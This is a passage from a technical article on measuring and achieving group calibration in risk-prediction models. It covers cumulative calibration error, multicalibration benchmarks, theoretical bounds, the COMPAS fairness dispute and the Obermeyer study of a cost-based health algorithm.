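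They prefer the estimated cumulative calibration error (ECCE), which needs neither bins nor a smoothing width. Sort the group by score, choose any unbroken range of scores, and add up outcome minus score for everyone in that range. ECCE is the largest total, ignoring its sign, divided by the size of the whole group:

ECCE = (1/n) × max over score ranges of |Σ (outcome − score)|

In group B, the worst range of scores covers either half of the group. An error of 0.09 in half the group gives an ECCE of 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045. The ECCE therefore reflects both the size of an error and the share of people affected, although errors that alternate in sign between neighbouring scores can still partly cancel.

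| Measure | True value for group B | Typical value for 50 people with perfect scores near 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | 0.05 |
| Binned ECE | 0.09 with two bins | 0.11 with five bins |
| Smoothed ECE | up to 0.09, depending on the width | depends on the width |
| ECCE | 0.045 | up to 0.10 |

ECCE is no less noisy than the others in a small group. Its advantage is that the expected noise follows from the scores themselves.

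### Large errors and strong evidence

Dividing ECCE by that noise gives its standardized form, ECCE/σ, where

σ = √(Σ score × (1 − score)) ÷ n.

For a perfectly calibrated group, the average of ECCE/σ is at most about 1.6. ECCE measures the size of the error, while ECCE/σ indicates whether there is evidence of any error.

Tax and colleagues illustrate the difference between the size of a calibration error and the strength of the evidence for it with two models that both have an ECCE of 0.05, which is 20σ for one and 2σ for the other. If every score were 0.3, the first result would require about 33,600 people and the second about 336. The first model is certainly miscalibrated. The second may be just as bad, but a perfect model could easily have produced the same result. With 3.4 million people, even an error of 0.005 would be 20σ, which is overwhelming evidence of an error that may be too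 small to matter.

The multicalibration error (MCE) extends this to many groups by taking the largest standardized value:

MCE = max over groups of (ECCE in group ÷ σ in group)

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, show why dividing by σ matters. They predicted which households in California had a tablet computer, then measured ECCE in up to 1,000 automatically generated groups, some with as few as ten households. Isotonic regression reduced the overall ECCE from 0.057 to 0.004 and the worst standardized result in any group from about 18σ to about 6σ. Without standardization, the largest group ECCE rose from 0.41 to 0.53, which would suggest that recalibration had done harm. But chance alone would produce an ECCE of about 0.2 in the groups concerned, even before allowing for the search through 1,000 groups.

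The benchmark of 1.6 applies to one group chosen in advance. Among 1,000 separate, perfectly calibrated groups, the largest error would typically be nearly 4σ, so an MCE of 4 may be little evidence of miscalibration.

Standardizing also makes errors in small groups easy to overlook. Suppose the scores are near 0.3 and are 0.15 too low for a group of 100 people but only 0.02 too low for a group of 10,000. The small group's error is about 3.3σ and the large group's about 4.4σ, so the MCE comes from the large group. Guy and colleagues accept this because they think users generally fix gross problems before refined ones. Overlooking small groups is a serious drawback in a fairness audit, so the auditor should also report each group's ECCE and σ.

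### Testing for a group that nobody has named

All these measures need a list of groups. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng and colleagues test whether any miscalibrated group exists at all. Let p̂(x) be the model's score for a person with features x, and p₀(x) the true chance. The auditor chooses a tolerance δ, and the miscalibrated set is everyone whose score is off by more than that:

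A_δ = {x : |p̂(x) − p₀(x)| > δ}.

The null hypothesis is that at most a share ε of the population has a score that is off by more than δ. In the main version ε is zero, so the hypothesis is that nobody's is.

Since nobody knows p₀, the test has to search for the set. In the simplest version, which looks only for scores that are too low, it works as follows:

1. Use part of the audit data to train several models that predict the residual, meaning the outcome minus the score.
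2. Sort the remaining people by predicted residual, with the largest first.
3. Go down the list, keeping a running total of (outcome − score − δ) × predicted residual. If the residual models have found a real problem, the total climbs through the affected people and then levels off or falls.
4. Take the highest point that any of the running totals reaches.
5. Simulate outcomes many times as if every score were too low by exactly δ, and reject the null hypothesis if the real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

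Because the search and the test use different people, chance patterns in the training part do not cause extra false alarms. Trying more residual models reduces power only slightly, and it helps to try different kinds. For example, random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, while a form of logistic regression did better.

The test needs far less data than methods designed to identify or repair every group. The 2023 preprint of *Is this model reliable for everyone?* describes an audit of a model that predicted whether patients at a San Francisco hospital would die within a year. With a tolerance of 0.025 and samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients, the test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other tests. Follow-up plots showed that the model had underestimated the risk for patients under 60 with scores above 40%.

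A rejection shows that some group is miscalibrated but doesn't identify it. For a clue to which group it is, the auditor shuffles one variable at a time and measures how far the test statistic falls. Failing to reject is even less informative, since the sample may be too small or the residual models may have missed a miscalibrated group.

### An audit of skin-cancer classifiers

Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, applied this test to the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma detection contest, a combination of 18 image networks, each trained five times. They used the contest's 10,982 test images, including 261 melanomas, and 603 images from a New York cancer centre, including 95 melanomas. They also tested two of the individual networks, only one of which used patient details such as age and sex.

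The test detected both overestimation and underestimation for all three models on both datasets. For the winning model, the test statistic on the contest images was 127.33 for overestimation and 8.45 for underestimation. On the New York images, the figures were 9.26 and 9.51. Dominique and colleagues conclude that the model was more prone to overestimate risk on the contest images, but they also attribute the difference between the two statistics to the number of cases behind each, so the ratio of about 15 does not measure the relative size of the errors.

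Age was the most important variable after the score in nearly every test. Sex often ranked next, and the hospital or the site of the lesion sometimes appeared too. For the network that used patient details, age was not a leading factor in overestimation on the contest images, which may mean that those details helped. The rankings do not show which ages had the wrong scores or by how much.

Skin tone did not stand out as a source of miscalibration, but the data include too few images of darker skin to support Dominique and colleagues' description of the winning model as well calibrated in this respect. Only the New York images came with skin types, on a scale from I (the lightest) to VI. Of the 603 images, 22 were of type IV, including three melanomas, and none were of types V or VI. A melanoma rate of 3 in 22 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

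The tolerance was also zero, so even a trivial error counted as miscalibration. A tolerance of, say, five points would have made a rejection much more informative.

### Why the choice of groups needs a reason

With a tolerance of zero and enough data, practically every model would fail. A model is by definition miscalibrated for the group of everyone whose score is too low, and for the group of everyone whose score is too high. Both groups would be empty only if the model gave each person's exact chance of the outcome. It would be more absurd still to treat the 15 people out of 50 who had the outcome as a group. Their outcome rate is 100% and their average score is 30%, but nobody could have identified them beforehand.

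Requiring groups to be defined by combinations of recorded features doesn't, in practice, prevent groups that are effectively selected by outcome. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million combinations, and some of these will pick out mostly people who happened to have the outcome.

Guy and colleagues recommend building groups from variables that experts know or suspect to be causally important. Otherwise, the worst group may have little relevance to fairness. In their smaller study of Orange County, which used 233 variables, the worst group after isotonic regression depended on the language spoken, the sexes of the householders, whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about a telephone, and two sets of sampling weights. Its error was about 4.5σ, not far above what a search through 1,000 groups could produce by chance.

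Choosing groups by hand can be difficult. Tax and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups. For part of their own evaluation, Tax and colleagues took a short list of groups from a benchmark by Hansen and colleagues. An auditor has good reason to choose a group if there is a legal duty towards its members, if wrong scores would lead to a decision that harms them, or if a known mechanism could make their scores wrong, such as a risk tool leaving out sex. An automatic search can suggest other groups, but the auditor should check any group it finds on new data before trusting the estimated size of the error.

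## When ordinary training calibrates groups by itself

Many models need no separate correction for any group, because a model that is miscalibrated for a group could still lower its loss. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients are over 80 and their scores are on average 0.09 too low. Raising those scores by 0.09 would cut the Brier score for the whole hospital by 0.1 × 0.09², or about 0.0008. Training makes reductions like this one, so once it has made nearly all of them, no large group's scores can still be far off on average.

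### A bound on the average error

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, make this argument precise. They compare a model with an ideal predictor, which knows each person's features and group and gives the true chance of the outcome for people of that description. The model's excess risk is its expected loss minus the ideal predictor's. It limits the average group calibration gap:

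E[ |f(X) − P(Y = 1 | f(X), A)| ] ≤ √(excess risk ÷ κ)

The left side is the average, over the whole population, of the gap between each person's score and the outcome rate among members of the same group with the same score. The constant κ depends on the loss. It is 1 for the Brier score and about 2.9 for log loss with base-2 logarithms. With the Brier score, an excess risk of 0.01 therefore means the average gap is at most 0.1.

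Liu and colleagues state their theorem with a factor of 4 in front of the square root, which would give 0.4. They need the larger factor for a related quantity, the difference between a group's outcome rate at a given score and everyone's rate at that score. For the calibration gap alone, their proof gives a factor of 1.

The bound has a short proof for the Brier score, where excess risk is the average squared difference between the model's score and the true chance. Among members of one group with a score of 0.3, the outcome rate is the average of their true chances, so the calibration error is the average difference between the true chance and 0.3. Differences in opposite directions partly cancel, so the square of this average cannot exceed the average of the squared differences. Averaging over all groups and scores shows that the mean squared calibration error is at most the excess risk.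 The mean size of an error is never more than the square root of the mean squared error, so it is at most the square root of the excess risk.

In the earlier loan example, the recalibrated scores were 0.01 too low for group A (90% of applicants) and 0.09 too high for group B. The excess risk is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.0009, so the average gap can be at most 0.03. The actual average gap is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.018.

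The theorem holds for any score, including one from a model that isn't given group membership. But it is useful only if there is reason to think the excess risk is small.

### Where excess risk comes from

For the Brier score, Liu and colleagues split it into three parts:

excess risk = loss from limited training + loss from an inflexible model + loss from not knowing the group

The loss from limited training is the difference in loss between the trained model and the best model of the same type, and it shrinks as the training data grow. The loss from an inflexible model is the difference in loss between that best model and the best possible predictor based on the same features. For example, a logistic regression that gives a late payment the same weight for everybody cannot learn that late payments predict default better in one group than in another.

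The loss from not knowing the group is the average variance of the true chance among people who have identical features but belong to different groups. If nothing in the loan applicants' files distinguishes A from B, this variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.0009, which is the whole excess risk in that example. More data or a bigger network would not reduce it. The loss is zero if the features reveal the group, or if the group makes no difference to the outcome once the features are known. Deleting the column for sex can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on what the other columns contain.

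Liu and colleagues tested these ideas on the Adult dataset, which has 14 features for 48,842 people. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then plotted the observed rate in each tenth of the scores by gender and by race. The 95% confidence intervals for the groups overlapped, and they still overlapped in every tenth after the researchers removed the group variable. They found similar results for age, education, working hours and combinations of race and gender.

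Overlapping intervals are weak evidence, especially for small groups, whose intervals are wide. Changes in the gap between groups' outcome rates at the same score are more informative. The gap shrank when the model had more training data and grew when Liu and colleagues removed features or restricted the model's weights more tightly.

Kelly and Smyth's census model, which predicted the same kind of outcome, was wrong by an average of 20.67% before recalibration. The theorem implies that a model with an average gap that large has an excess risk of at least 0.2067², or about 0.04. The two results are compatible because the census model's loss was far above the lowest possible.

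### Why small groups can still go wrong

The theorem limits an average over everyone, and a small group hardly affects that average. Suppose the scores are 0.3 too low for 2% of the population and exactly right for the other 98%. The average gap is then 0.006 and the excess risk is 0.0018. A developer would be satisfied with both figures, even though the scores are too inaccurate to use for the small group.

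For a single group, the bound becomes

√(excess risk ÷ (κ × the group's share of the population)).

Liu and colleagues again state a larger factor, 2, than their proof requires. With the smaller factor, the bound is 0.095 for group B in the loan example, which is a tenth of the applicants and has an actual error of 0.09. For a 2% group and an excess risk of 0.01, the bound is 0.71, which is too high to be useful. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.05 for that group, the excess risk would have to be at most 0.00005.

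Nobody can check whether a model meets such a target, because the ideal predictor's loss is unknown. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they varied the amount of data and the number of features in their experiments. The theorem explains why groups are often calibrated, but an auditor can't use it to certify a particular model.

A better proof could not remove the square root. Liu and colleagues construct a problem in which each person is a point on a circle, the chance of the outcome rises from 1/4 on one side to 3/4 on the other, and the model must learn the direction of the rise from n examples. The excess risk of a least-squares fit falls as 1/n, but there is a substantial chance that the group calibration gap is at least proportional to 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, the excess risk would then fall by a factor of 100, but the gap by a factor of only 10. No other way of fitting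 the same type of model does fundamentally better.

In a version of the problem with a small group, that group's gap is at least proportional to 1/√(pn), where p is its share of the population. The product pn is roughly the number of its members in the training data, which may be small even in a dataset of a million people.

### Neural networks that are far from ideal

On many tasks, no available model comes close to the ideal predictor, so *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) compares a network only with slightly larger networks.

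Suppose a network of n nodes is miscalibrated for some group, and a small network of k nodes can identify that group from the features and the score. Adding a suitable multiple of the small network's output to the score would reduce the squared loss, and the corrected predictor is a network of n + k + 2 nodes. So if networks of that size can achieve only slightly lower loss than networks of n nodes, a network of n nodes that has minimized its loss must be nearly calibrated for every such group.

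The exceptions are sizes at which k + 2 extra nodes would reduce the lowest achievable loss by more than some amount α. Błasiok and colleagues show that there are at most (k + 2)/α such sizes, because the lowest achievable loss starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0. At any other size, the calibration error is at most √(α + ε), where ε is the amount by which the network's loss exceeds the minimum for its size.

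For groups that 100 nodes can identify and an error of at most 0.1, α is 0.01 and there are at most 10,200 unlucky sizes, about 1% of all sizes up to a million. But this error is the group's average error multiplied by its share of the population. A group that makes up 2% of the population can never exceed 0.02 on this measure, so a limit of 0.1 guarantees nothing about it. Keeping that group's average error within 0.05 requires a limit of 0.001. There could then be as many as 102 million unlucky sizes, possibly including every size below that number. Penalizing network size avoids the unlucky sizes, but such a strict limit would still require very large networks.

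The proof also assumes unlimited data and computing power. It applies to a network that has nearly minimized its loss on the whole population, but does not show that the usual training methods achieve this. Błasiok and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that fairness "comes for free", partly because a network cannot be expected to protect groups that it cannot identify from the features. The result also does not extend to every type of model. For example, the logistic regression with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated overall. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, also object that, in practice, the theorem does not identify which groups a particular network will be calibrated for.

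### A benchmark of nine datasets

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of whether real models behave this way. It covers five tabular datasets, two image datasets and two text datasets.

| Dataset | Cases | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 196,000 Californian adults | Income above $50,000 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,000 phone calls | Client takes out a term deposit |
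| Credit Default | 30,000 people in Taiwan | Default on card debt |
| HMDA | 114,000 Texas mortgage applications | Approval |
| MEPS | 11,000 records of US households | At least 10 medical visits |
| CelebA | 200,000 photographs of celebrities | Hair color |
| Camelyon17 | 450,000 images of lymph node tissue | Tumor present |
| Civil Comments | 450,000 online comments | Toxic comment |
| Amazon Polarity | 400,000 product reviews | Favorable rating |

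The researchers defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, each with at least 0.5% of the cases. The groups included Black women in the income data, married people over 60 in the credit data, comments that mention Muslims, and reviews that contain the word "book".

They compared plain training with two kinds of correction, ordinary recalibration (such as isotonic regression) and multicalibration. For multicalibration, they used an algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (HKRR) and a family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (HJZ). Every method had the same total amount of labelled data. Plain training used all of it, while the multicalibration runs on tabular data held back between 5% and 100% of it for the correction.

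On the tabular data alone, Hansen and colleagues ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models. They picked the settings with the lowest worst-group error on validation data. Multicalibration therefore benefited from extensive tuning, while isotonic regression has no settings to tune.

The table gives the worst-group calibration error on MEPS, measured by smoothed ECE.

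| Model | Plain training | Isotonic regression | HKRR | HJZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

The neural network, random forest and logistic regression were already well calibrated overall, with an error of about 0.02, and no correction significantly improved calibration in their worst group. The other three models were badly calibrated overall and had much larger group errors. Isotonic regression alone reduced naive Bayes's error from 0.287 to 0.122, most of the way to HKRR's 0.104, but it did not help the decision tree or the support vector machine.

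HKRR's result and its accuracy of 83.5% are the same in every row, probably because the winning setting gave all the training data to the correction and none to the original model, which the search allowed. If so, HKRR was closer to a replacement for naive Bayes than a repair of it.

MEPS is also small for this purpose. A group at the 0.5% minimum would have about 55 members in the whole dataset and fewer in the test set. Chance alone can produce an error of more than 0.1 in the worst of 20 groups that small, so much of the 0.08 error in the top rows could be noise, which no correction can remove.

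The larger tabular datasets are better evidence. On ACS Income, Bank Marketing and Credit Default, multicalibration reduced the worst-group error of the well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. Repeating the tabular experiments with different groups gave broadly the same conclusions.

The exception was the mortgage data, where multicalibration reduced the worst-group error of the same three types of model by 0.03 to 0.07. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the task was harder and that plain training had left the models less well calibrated. However, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest with 40% of the training data held back, while its accuracy was highest with only 10% held back. Choosing the lower error reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

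### Images and text

Plain training did less well on images and text. HKRR reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer on Camelyon17 and from 0.094 to 0.047 for a ResNet on the Amazon reviews, but the ResNet's accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.8%.

Isotonic regression helped in four of the six experiments and did best on Civil Comments. There, the DistilBERT language model had a worst-group error of 0.060 after plain training, 0.043 after either kind of multicalibration, and 0.032 after isotonic regression. Isotonic regression applies the same correction to every group, so it cannot close a gap between groups, but it can remove error that all groups share. DistilBERT's overall error fell from 0.021 to 0.005, so some of its worst-group error was shared by all groups.

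It isn't clear why images and text differ from tables. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned to represent the groups. In a table, race or age is often a column that the model can use directly, whereas a network has to work out from the pixels which hospital a tissue image came from. The image and text datasets are also mostly larger, which gives multicalibration more data and makes a real improvement easier to detect.

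Hansen and colleagues advise trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst-group error is then acceptable. Isotonic regression has no settings to choose and takes far less computation than multicalibration. Searching through multicalibration's settings took an hour or two for a single tabular model.

### A later test that disagrees

In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) concluded that plain training often does not produce multicalibrated scores. They tested six tasks, three of which used US census data and had around 50 groups each, and corrected each model with their own multicalibration method. They scaled outcomes that are quantities, such as income, to run from 0 to 1. The error in the table is the worst-group smoothed ECE.

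| Task | Original model | Squared loss, before and after | Worst-group error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of skin lesion | ResNet | 0.226, 0.148 | 0.291, 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | Linear | 0.183, 0.143 | 0.282, 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | DistilBERT | 0.059, 0.052 | 0.119, 0.025 |
| Amount of income | Linear | 0.041, 0.036 | 0.155, 0.044 |
| Age from a photograph | ResNet | 0.005, 0.001 | 0.111, 0.021 |
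| Travel time to work | Linear | 0.030, 0.030 | 0.072, 0.032 |

These improvements are large, but they contradict Hansen and colleagues less than they appear to. All three models for the census data were linear, so they may have been too inflexible for the task. The correction cut the squared loss on the yes-or-no income task by 0.04, so the original model's excess risk was at least 0.04. Under the bound of Liu and colleagues, a model with that much excess risk could have an average group error of 0.2. On the travel-time task, the correction reduced the loss by only 0.0004, and the original model's worst-group error was the smallest of the six.

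A far simpler correction, which only brings each group's average score close to its average outcome, had already reduced the worst-group error on the yes-or-no income task to 0.094, so the linear model's errors were evidently crude.

The comparison also favored correction in two ways. The original models were not trained on the data used for the corrections, whereas those in Hansen and colleagues' benchmark were. Jin and colleagues also did not try isotonic regression, so their results do not show how much of the improvement required knowledge of the groups.

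The results on images and comments are harder to dismiss, because they involve flexible networks and agree with what Hansen and colleagues found for the same kinds of data. Meta has nonetheless found multicalibration useful enough to put Tax and colleagues' method into hundreds of its production models. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon were still asking in 2026 whether explicit multicalibration justifies the training data it uses.

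### When to rely on plain training

The evidence supports relying on ordinary training to calibrate a group when the features identify who belongs to it (or membership makes no difference to the outcome once the features are known), the model is flexible enough to use that information, and the training data include many of the group's members. A neural network or random forest trained on a large table that includes age and sex will often meet these conditions for groups defined by age or sex. A risk tool that omits sex may fail the first condition, however much data it is trained on.

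Good overall calibration is an encouraging sign for the kinds of model that Hansen and colleagues tested, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration within any particular group.

A developer can test whether a model lacks information about a group by training it twice, once with group membership as a feature and once without, and comparing the losses on held-out members of the group rather than on the whole population. If the scores for a group that makes up 2% of the population are 0.3 too low, correcting them would lower the Brier score by 0.09 within the group but by only 0.0018 overall, a change that would be easy to mistake for noise.

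Even a team that cares only about accuracy has a reason to check calibration within groups. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a team that finds a miscalibrated group has also found a way to reduce the model's loss.

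## What a group-calibrated score does not guarantee

A risk tool can pass a group calibration check and still be open to serious objections. Its false alarms may fall mainly on one group, it may be designed to predict the wrong outcome, or its scores may barely differ from person to person.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS bases its ratings on about two dozen items, including age, criminal history, drug problems and employment. Ratings of 1 to 4 mean low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Judges in Broward County use it to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the ratings of people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 with their later records. The percentages below come from the counts in its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which combines medium and high ratings as "higher risk" and defines reoffending as a new arrest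 within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica's charge of racial bias rests on the last two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating, while white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis. Its statisticians reran the numbers and replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both races, as the third row shows.

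ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. ProPublica grouped people by whether they reoffended and looked at how COMPAS had rated them. Northpointe grouped people by rating and looked at how many reoffended, which is close to a check of calibration. COMPAS ratings are not probabilities, so the test is whether Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffend at the same rate. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, plotted these rates at each of the ten ratings and found them similar for the two groups.

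Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating, so the small differences that remain do not support ProPublica's charge. Correcting them would mean raising Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants', which would probably widen the gap in false alarms.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the two-year datasets, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. For example, if a dataset includes too many reoffenders, the first three percentages in each column would be too high, but the false alarm rate would not change, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

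### Why the false alarm rates differ

The gap in false alarms comes largely from the difference in base rates. Let p be a group's base rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags as higher risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the tool flags N × p × TPR of them. For every flagged reoffender there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people who do not reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the identity in Chouldechova's paper:

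FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, along with 200 people who do not reoffend, so the FPR is 200/500, or 0.40. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 people who do not reoffend, so the FPR is 120/700, or 0.17. The false positive rate is more than twice as high in the first group, even though the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

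By the same calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the FPR gap in Broward County. If white defendants had the same base rate as Black defendants, with PPV and TPR unchanged, their FPR would have been 38% instead of 23%. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white ones, which more than offset its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants.

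The gap also appears among people without long records. Chouldechova found that it persisted among defendants charged only with misdemeanors who had similar numbers of prior offenses.

### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different base rates and an imperfect tool's flags are equally likely to be correct in both, the tool cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate across the groups. The paper treats equally reliable flags as a consequence of group calibration, but they follow from it only in special cases, such as when the score has just two values.

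Suppose half of group A reoffend. A calibrated model gives 45% of the group a score of 0.67 and the rest 0.36. In group B, 30% reoffend, and the model gives 39% of the group a score of 0.46 and the rest 0.20. A court that detains everyone above 0.4 would detain, in each group, 60% of the people who would reoffend and 30% of those who would not. The error rates match because the detained members of A are more likely to reoffend than the detained members of B. But the match depends on the threshold, because at 0.5 the court would detain nobody in B.

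Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, avoid this dependence by comparing average scores. In addition to group calibration, they require two conditions they call balance. People who have the outcome should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

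The reason takes two lines. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y that of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If two groups have the same x and y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if x is 1 and y is 0. In the example just given, people who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.45 in A and 0.28 in B, even though the error rates at the threshold are equal.

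Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning probabilities, so a judge who replaced the model would face the same limits.

Pleiss and colleagues studied a weaker requirement, that groups be equal in only one kind of error. Calibrated scores can sometimes meet it, but no method does better than deliberately withholding information about the group with the lower error. Suppose that half of A and 30% of B reoffend, and that people who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.25 in A and 0.15 in B. If nobody can improve the predictions for A, equality requires making those for B worse. Replacing the scores of a random two-thirds of B with the group's base rate, 0.30, raises the average score of people in B who do not reoffend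 to 0.25 and keeps B's scores calibrated.

Discarding predictions by coin toss helps nobody in A, and it lowers the average score of reoffenders in B from 0.65 to 0.42, compared with 0.75 in A. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this, especially in medicine or criminal justice, and suggest that it may be better to choose between calibration and equal error rates.

### Where COMPAS is miscalibrated

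The argument about race drew attention away from groups for which COMPAS is miscalibrated, such as women. Of the people it rated high risk, 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Hamilton (2019), in *The sexist algorithm*, concludes that COMPAS distinguishes reoffenders from others reasonably well within each sex but puts women in the higher risk categories too often. A separate correction curve for women could therefore remove much of the error. Northpointe sells a version of the test for women, but Broward County was not using it.

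Scores for Hispanic defendants are harder to correct. Hamilton (2019) found in *The Biased Algorithm* that 57% of Hispanic defendants rated high risk reoffended, compared with 75% of non-Hispanic defendants. On the separate scale for violent crime, 8% of Hispanic defendants rated medium risk committed a new violent offense, compared with 27% of the others. Each extra point on the general scale also raised the odds of reoffending by less for Hispanic defendants. A correction would therefore have to compress the differences between their scores as well as lower them, so the calibrated scores would be less informative about each person.

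The broad pattern of overestimated risk has better support than the rates at individual ratings, because the Hispanic sample is small. Fewer than 900 of the 6,172 people in the general dataset were neither Black nor white, and only some of those were Hispanic. On the violence scale, the Hispanic reoffending rate drops to 0% at a rating of 7, rises sharply at 8 and 9, and returns to 0% at 10, which looks like chance.

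Hamilton also criticizes COMPAS because Hispanic reoffenders had lower average ratings than other reoffenders. But this is a failure of balance, and it can occur in a perfectly calibrated tool because Hispanic defendants have a lower base rate of reoffending.

Courts disagree about whether a tool needs testing in each group before officials may use it. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Canadian Supreme Court ruled for an Indigenous prisoner because nobody had validated the risk tools on Indigenous people. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS but required a written warning that it might disproportionately classify minorities as high risk.

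### A calibrated prediction of the wrong outcome

Every check so far compares scores with a recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor proxy for what the user cares about, a model can pass every check and still give misleading scores.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its program if they scored in the top 3%. The developer trained the tool to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more.

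The score was well calibrated by race as a prediction of costs, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had similar average costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the cutoff for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anemia than white patients with the same score.

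The explanation is that the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Poverty can make it harder to reach a clinic even with insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust and to discrimination by doctors. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. Among patients with a predicted cost of $8,000, white patients would then have four conditions and Black patients would have five. More accurate cost predictions would reproduce this difference more exactly.

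Recalibrating to the recorded costs cannot reveal the problem, because the error is in the outcome the map is fitted to. Fitting a separate map for each race would not help, since both would map a score of $8,000 to costs of $8,000. More data or a lower training loss would not help either. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap only because they could link the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results.

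Changing the outcome that the model predicted raised the share of Black patients in the top 3% of scores. Three new models used the same training method and excluded race as a feature. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The top group from the conditions model accounted for a smaller share of all costs than the top group from the total cost model (12.1% against 16.5%), but a larger share of active chronic conditions (14.8% against 10.5%).

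The developer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors who reviewed the original scores had corrected much less of the problem. Patients in the program were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had been chosen at random from people with similar scores.

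Rearrest may have the same defect. A tool like COMPAS predicts who will be arrested again, but courts want to know who will commit another crime, and

chance of rearrest = chance of reoffending × chance of arrest if the person reoffends.

Suppose 40% of people with a given score are rearrested in each of two groups, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The true reoffending rates at that score are then 50% and 67%, so the score overstates the risk of the more heavily policed group relative to the other. Equalizing false positive rates would not solve this, because those rates are calculated from the same arrest records.

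The features can have the same fault as the outcome. Kusner and Loftus warn that a count of previous offenses can reflect historical racial bias in policing (essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*).

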